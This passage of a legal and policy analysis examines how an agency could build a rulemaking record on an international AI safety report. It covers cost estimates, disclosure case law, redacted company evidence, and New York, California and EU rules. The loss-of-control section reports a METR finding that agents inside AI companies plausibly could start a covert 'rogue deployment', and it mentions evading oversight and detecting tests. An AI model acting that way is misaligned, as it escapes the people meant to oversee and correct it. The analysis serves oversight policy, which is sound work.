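On costs, the agency would have to do nearly all the work itself. The Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) that EPA had acted unreasonably when it ignored cost in deciding whether it was "appropriate" to regulate power plants, and the imagined statute mentions cost outright. An agency that cannot estimate a rule's benefits can at least calculate how large they would have to be. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year, and testing costs $5 million per model. The total is $200 million a year. If a serious cyberattack does $1 billion of damage, the rule pays for itself by preventing one such attack every five years:

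attacks the rule must prevent each year = yearly cost / damage per attack = 0.2

The agency would then have to explain why one attack in five years is a plausible number. The calculation isn't evidence for that number, but commenters can see from it exactly which assumption to dispute.

### Adding a duty on loss of control

If the agency added a third duty, requiring the same developers to guard against loss of control, the record would become weaker at almost every step.

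The Report's main finding on the hazard, that the systems of late 2025 lacked the necessary abilities, would now count against the rule. The agency would have to rely on later evidence, such as the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without people knowing. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration because METR had access to the internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. But "plausibly" and "minimal" are large qualifications, and a small rogue deployment that staff could find and stop would not meet the Report's definition of a loss of control.

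METR's result also shows a flaw in the rule's design. The result concerned agents already at work inside companies, but the rule requires tests only before release, so a developer could use a model internally for months before having to test it. The agency would have to require tests earlier, when a company begins to use a model extensively in its own work, and the Report's evidence on misuse by outsiders would not justify that.

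Testing is harder to defend here too, because a model's ability to recognise a test matters most when the test is for deception. The agency also cannot complete the cost comparison, because the Report gives no probability by which to multiply the harm.

The agency could still defend a modest duty more easily than a limit on training. METR's result supports requiring developers to monitor internal agents and report attempts to evade oversight. To require developers to keep a working way to shut a model down, the agency would need evidence that the chosen method works on the models the rule covers. The agency should put the loss-of-control duty in a separate part of the rule, with its own findings and a statement that the rest can stand without it, so that a court could strike down that part and leave the misuse tests in place.

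### Assessing the panel and filling the docket

The D.C. Circuit gave EPA credit for evaluating how the IPCC and other panels worked. An agency using the Report should publish a similar written evaluation with the proposal. The evaluation should cover the awkward facts: the chair has the final say, companies reviewed the draft, the review comments are unpublished, and the US government declined to back the 2026 edition. It could add that about 30 civil society organisations also reviewed the draft, including RAND and the Royal Society. The agency could also ask the secretariat to release the comments on the few sections it uses. If the secretariat refused, the agency could disclose the refusal in the evaluation, which would be better than leaving a challenger to discover it.

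Next, staff should trace each finding in the rule to the sentences in the Report that support it, and then to the studies those sentences cite. For the misuse rule this might mean a few dozen studies, far fewer than the Report's whole bibliography. Staff should read each one, put it in the docket (the public file for the rulemaking) and note its sample size, its date and who paid for it. They should look first for independent confirmation of the company-written sources, which the Report marks with asterisks. The agency could then show a court that it knew the studies themselves and not only the Report's summaries.

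### What an agency must disclose

The rule against keeping critical data from commenters comes from *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). EPA had based its dust limit for new cement plants partly on tests at existing plants. Manufacturers got the details of the tests only after the rule was final, and EPA then failed to answer their criticisms of the methods. The D.C. Circuit sent the standard back to EPA, and Judge Leventhal wrote that an agency may not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows.

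*American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008) extended this to partly hidden studies. The FCC had allowed companies to send internet signals over power lines, which amateur radio operators feared would interfere with their broadcasts. It relied on five studies by its own staff but released them only after adopting the rule, and blacked out passages it said it had not relied on. The court held that an agency cannot use the helpful parts of a study and hide the rest, which might contain contrary results or qualifications. Two of the three judges, Rogers and Tatel, later sat on the D.C. Circuit panel that upheld EPA's use of the IPCC reports in 2012, so that ruling was probably not meant to excuse an agency from showing its evidence.

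Brett Kavanaugh, the third judge on the radio case, objected that the APA's text requires no such disclosure. He is now on the Supreme Court, which has never squarely adopted the rule and could reject it. An agency would be unwise to plan on that, because even without the rule, a court that cannot see the evidence may find the agency's explanation inadequate.

However, this duty does not prevent an agency from relying on a published study without having the researchers' data. In *American Trucking Associations v. EPA* (2002), industry groups argued that EPA should have obtained and published the raw data behind studies that linked air pollution to deaths. The D.C. Circuit refused to require this, accepting that agencies would otherwise be unable to use much relevant research. The 2025 science order calls for more from federal agencies than the court required.

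These cases suggest that an agency relying on the Report should publish everything its staff used, including pages that don't help its case, but need not collect every developer's test logs. It could put a published study of virology troubleshooting in the docket even if the researchers withheld the questions because releasing them might spoil future tests or help someone build a weapon. If the agency obtained those questions and relied on them, it could no longer rely on *American Trucking*. It would have to give commenters some way to respond, such as by publishing the method, the scores and a few harmless examples.

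### Company-written and redacted evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, would be a hard case. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that abilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. An agency might want to use this estimate to explain why it should act before more capable models arrive.

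Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could accelerate other developers, which is a legitimate concern in this field for both safety and commercial reasons. METR had kept the right to reveal that redactions existed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

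If an agency's staff had read only the public version, the agency could put everything they had seen of the assessment in the docket, and *American Trucking* suggests that it would not have to demand the rest. But the pollution studies in that case had published methods and results that other scientists could examine, whereas outsiders cannot see most of what persuaded METR. The agency could cite the assessment as the opinion of an independent organisation with unusual access. Basing a finding on the figure of two would be much riskier, because the agency could not answer a commenter who asked how METR arrived at it.

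If the agency used legal powers to obtain the full version, it would understand the evidence better but have more trouble using it. Under *American Radio Relay League*, it would face pressure to disclose what it relied on, while a federal criminal law forbids officials to reveal trade secrets without legal authority. For confidential business data, agencies often publish averages or summaries. That works for the cost of a filter at 40 factories, but less well when the evidence comes from one company, because a summary may either reveal the secret or contain too little detail for anyone to challenge.

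Congress can change this balance by letting agencies withhold some evidence, but that permission has limits. In 2015, the Treasury tried to cut off FBME, a foreign bank, from the American financial system under a statute that allowed the government to show classified evidence to the judge alone. A federal district court halted the rule, partly because the Treasury had not disclosed unclassified material that it could have released. For AI, Congress could follow the Toxic Substances Control Act, which generally denies confidentiality to health and safety studies of chemicals but protects details of how companies make the chemicals. An AI statute might similarly make test results public while protecting training methods.

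Company evidence has weaknesses besides redaction. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. A survey of users of the company's models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, assessed the August report more favorably. METR had seen a private version of that report and agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

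An agency should not accept a company's assurance that its own model is safe without an outside review. A company's statement that its model is dangerous deserves somewhat more trust because it makes regulation more likely, though a company may also gain from making its product sound powerful. The strongest company evidence for the misuse rule would be specific incidents that someone outside the company, such as the victim or a government cybersecurity agency, has confirmed.

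### Making the finding and answering the Report's own doubts

Once the evidence is in the docket, the agency must reach its own conclusions. Writing "the Report finds that AI contributes to cyberattacks, and we agree" would not be enough. For cyber misuse, the agency might instead write that it finds a danger because criminals already use these models, incidents in 2026 show the models doing more of the work themselves, and the covered companies make many of the most capable ones. Each clause would cite a study or an incident, with the Report as one source among several. If a challenger discredited one study, the agency could show that the others still supported the finding. OSHA lost a case in 1992 because it had not made such separate findings.

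The agency should also go looking for passages that hurt its case. Each section of the Report lists evidence gaps for future research, and a challenger's lawyers would probably start there. For the misuse rule, the agency would have to answer at least these points:

- It is hard to tell how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds back people who want biological weapons. The agency could reply that the statute covers models that contribute to a danger, and that a model can do so by removing one obstacle of several.
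- People can use models with public weights outside monitored settings. The agency could answer that the rule would at least find dangers in those models before release, when the developer can still change them. It would have to concede that it cannot reach smaller developers or models already in circulation.
- Risk management will probably fail to prevent some incidents. This supports the reporting duty, and the agency only has to show that the rule reduces harm.

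The second reply is the weakest. If commenters showed that models the rule doesn't cover were nearly as capable as those it does, the agency might have to lower the revenue threshold or accept a much smaller estimate of the benefits.

### Evidence that appears before the final rule

Suppose the agency proposes the rule in March 2027 and finishes it 18 months later. If the length of tasks that agents can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR estimated in November 2026, it would grow by a factor of 32 in that period. At least one new edition of the Report might also appear.

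Courts do not require an agency to start again whenever the facts change. In *Vermont Yankee*, the Supreme Court repeated an old warning that agencies would never finish anything if every new fact gave litigants a right to a rehearing. But the D.C. Circuit held in *Catawba County v. EPA* (2009) that an agency must deal reasonably with newly acquired evidence. How it does so depends on how the evidence affects the rule.

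An agency usually does not need to reopen comment for new evidence that merely confirms its proposal. In *Solite Corp. v. EPA* (1991), the D.C. Circuit let EPA add data that expanded on and confirmed what it had already published, provided the addition did not prejudice anyone. If the proposal cited 20 AI-assisted intrusions, the final rule could probably cite five more of the same kind.

An agency has to allow comment on new evidence that its rule depends on. After a court told the Securities and Exchange Commission to consider the costs of a rule on mutual funds, the commission reissued the rule eight days later, using an industry survey that was not in its record. It lost again in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2006) because nobody had been able to comment on the survey. Challengers to EPA's repeal of the endangerment finding now make a similar complaint about the agency's futility modelling.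 An AI agency would face the same objection if it switched the basis of its loss-of-control finding from the Report to a new METR study after the comment period.

An agency needs to answer evidence that contradicts its proposal, even if no commenter raises it. If the next edition of the Report found that defenders had gained more from AI than attackers, the agency could not keep quoting the 2026 edition without addressing the new finding. It could keep the rule if it explained why the danger remained.

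The agency can plan for all this in its proposal by announcing a date after which it will not routinely add studies, and by reserving a short second comment period for major developments. EPA often does this through a "notice of data availability", which puts new material in the docket and invites comments on it alone. The agency could also avoid findings that will soon be outdated. "Models can complete 27-hour tasks" will be out of date within months, but "models had reached this level by November 2026, and we expect newer ones to match or exceed it" should last until the rule is final. The agency could cite METR's redacted assessment as a warning that the pace may change.

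### Where such a rule could arise now

New York is the most likely place for an early test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It will need more staff before it can examine dozens of studies.

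The act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lets the office adopt rules to implement the law and consider additional requirements for reporting or publishing information. It already contains the reporting half of the hypothetical rule, since developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The testing half is harder to fit in, because the act makes large developers publish and follow a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks but does not prescribe tests. The office might exceed its powers if it ordered specific tests, however good its evidence. New York's highest court struck down a state health agency's smoking restrictions in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987) because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. Spangler reports that Hochul has said the state could also require an AI "kill switch", and the office would have the same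 difficulty imposing that by rule.

The office would soon find the Report useful for a rule within its powers. New York's administrative procedure law generally requires an agency to cite and summarise each scientific study or report that served as a basis for a rule, and to explain how it was used. This requirement serves much the same purpose as *Portland Cement*, which does not bind state agencies.

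The office may struggle to use its own best evidence because incident reports and developers' assessments of risks from internal use are exempt from New York's public records law. From 2028 the office must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. But if only four companies file reports, even combined figures may be uninformative or reveal too much about one of them. The state would then hold some of the data that the Report lacks but be unable to show most of it to commenters.

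California's law, SB 53, leaves agencies much less room to make rules. An early version let the attorney general redefine which developers it covered in light of scientific literature and international standards. Legislators removed this power before the final vote, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations that recognise equivalent federal requirements. The Department of Technology must review recent evidence every year and recommend changes to the law's definitions. It could cite the Report when it does so, but it would be advising the legislature, not making a rule.

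The European Commission has a clearer opportunity to use the Report. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities serious enough to trigger extra duties. The Commission can change that threshold to reflect the state of the art through a delegated act, a rule that amends details of a law. The Report's evidence on post-training improvements is directly relevant to whether training operations are still a good measure. European courts usually defer to EU institutions on complex science but expect them to give reasons. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), about an antibiotic in animal feed, an EU court held that institutions departing from their scientific committee's opinion must give reasons of at least equal scientific quality. That case concerned an official advisory committee, so it would apply more naturally to the AI Act's own scientific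 panel than to the Report.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers of the largest models to report on their safety tests. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey industries important to national defence. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule. The government can also restrict models through export controls, but Congress exempted the main export control statute from the APA's rulemaking and judicial review provisions. An agency using export controls would therefore not need the kind of record described here, and companies would lose most of the protections that come with it.

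A new statute would be a firmer basis. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that Congress should let agencies begin formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. It cites as a model New York's original bill, which told companies to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The law that replaced that bill contains no such ban. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds a broad but imperfect consensus between governments and companies, with disagreements over definitions and scope that have often held up legislation. Those definitions matter as much to an agency as the science, because they determine which findings it has to make.

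### Who has already cited the Report

At least one legislative body has used the Report to argue for regulation. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), quoted the 2025 edition on the "evidence dilemma" in its opening paragraphs to answer critics who said the evidence was still too limited to justify regulation. This is a slightly generous use of the passage, which warns about acting too early as well as too late.

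The staff also used the Report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, its description of AI agents, and its projection that by 2026 some models would be trained with about 100 times as much computing power as in 2023. They did not use the Report to justify the bill's legal thresholds, such as 10^26 operations or $1 billion in damage. The final act's findings mention testimony from legislative hearings and the governor's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which was the ETO-hosted text's other main authority.

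Australia's industry department has summarised the 2026 edition for the public, including the statement that the Report makes no specific policy recommendations, but did not attach any regulatory decision to the summary. No US court or federal agency appears to have relied on the Report so far. California's legislators could quote it without disclosing the underlying studies or replying to its critics, because a legislature does not have to compile a rulemaking record.
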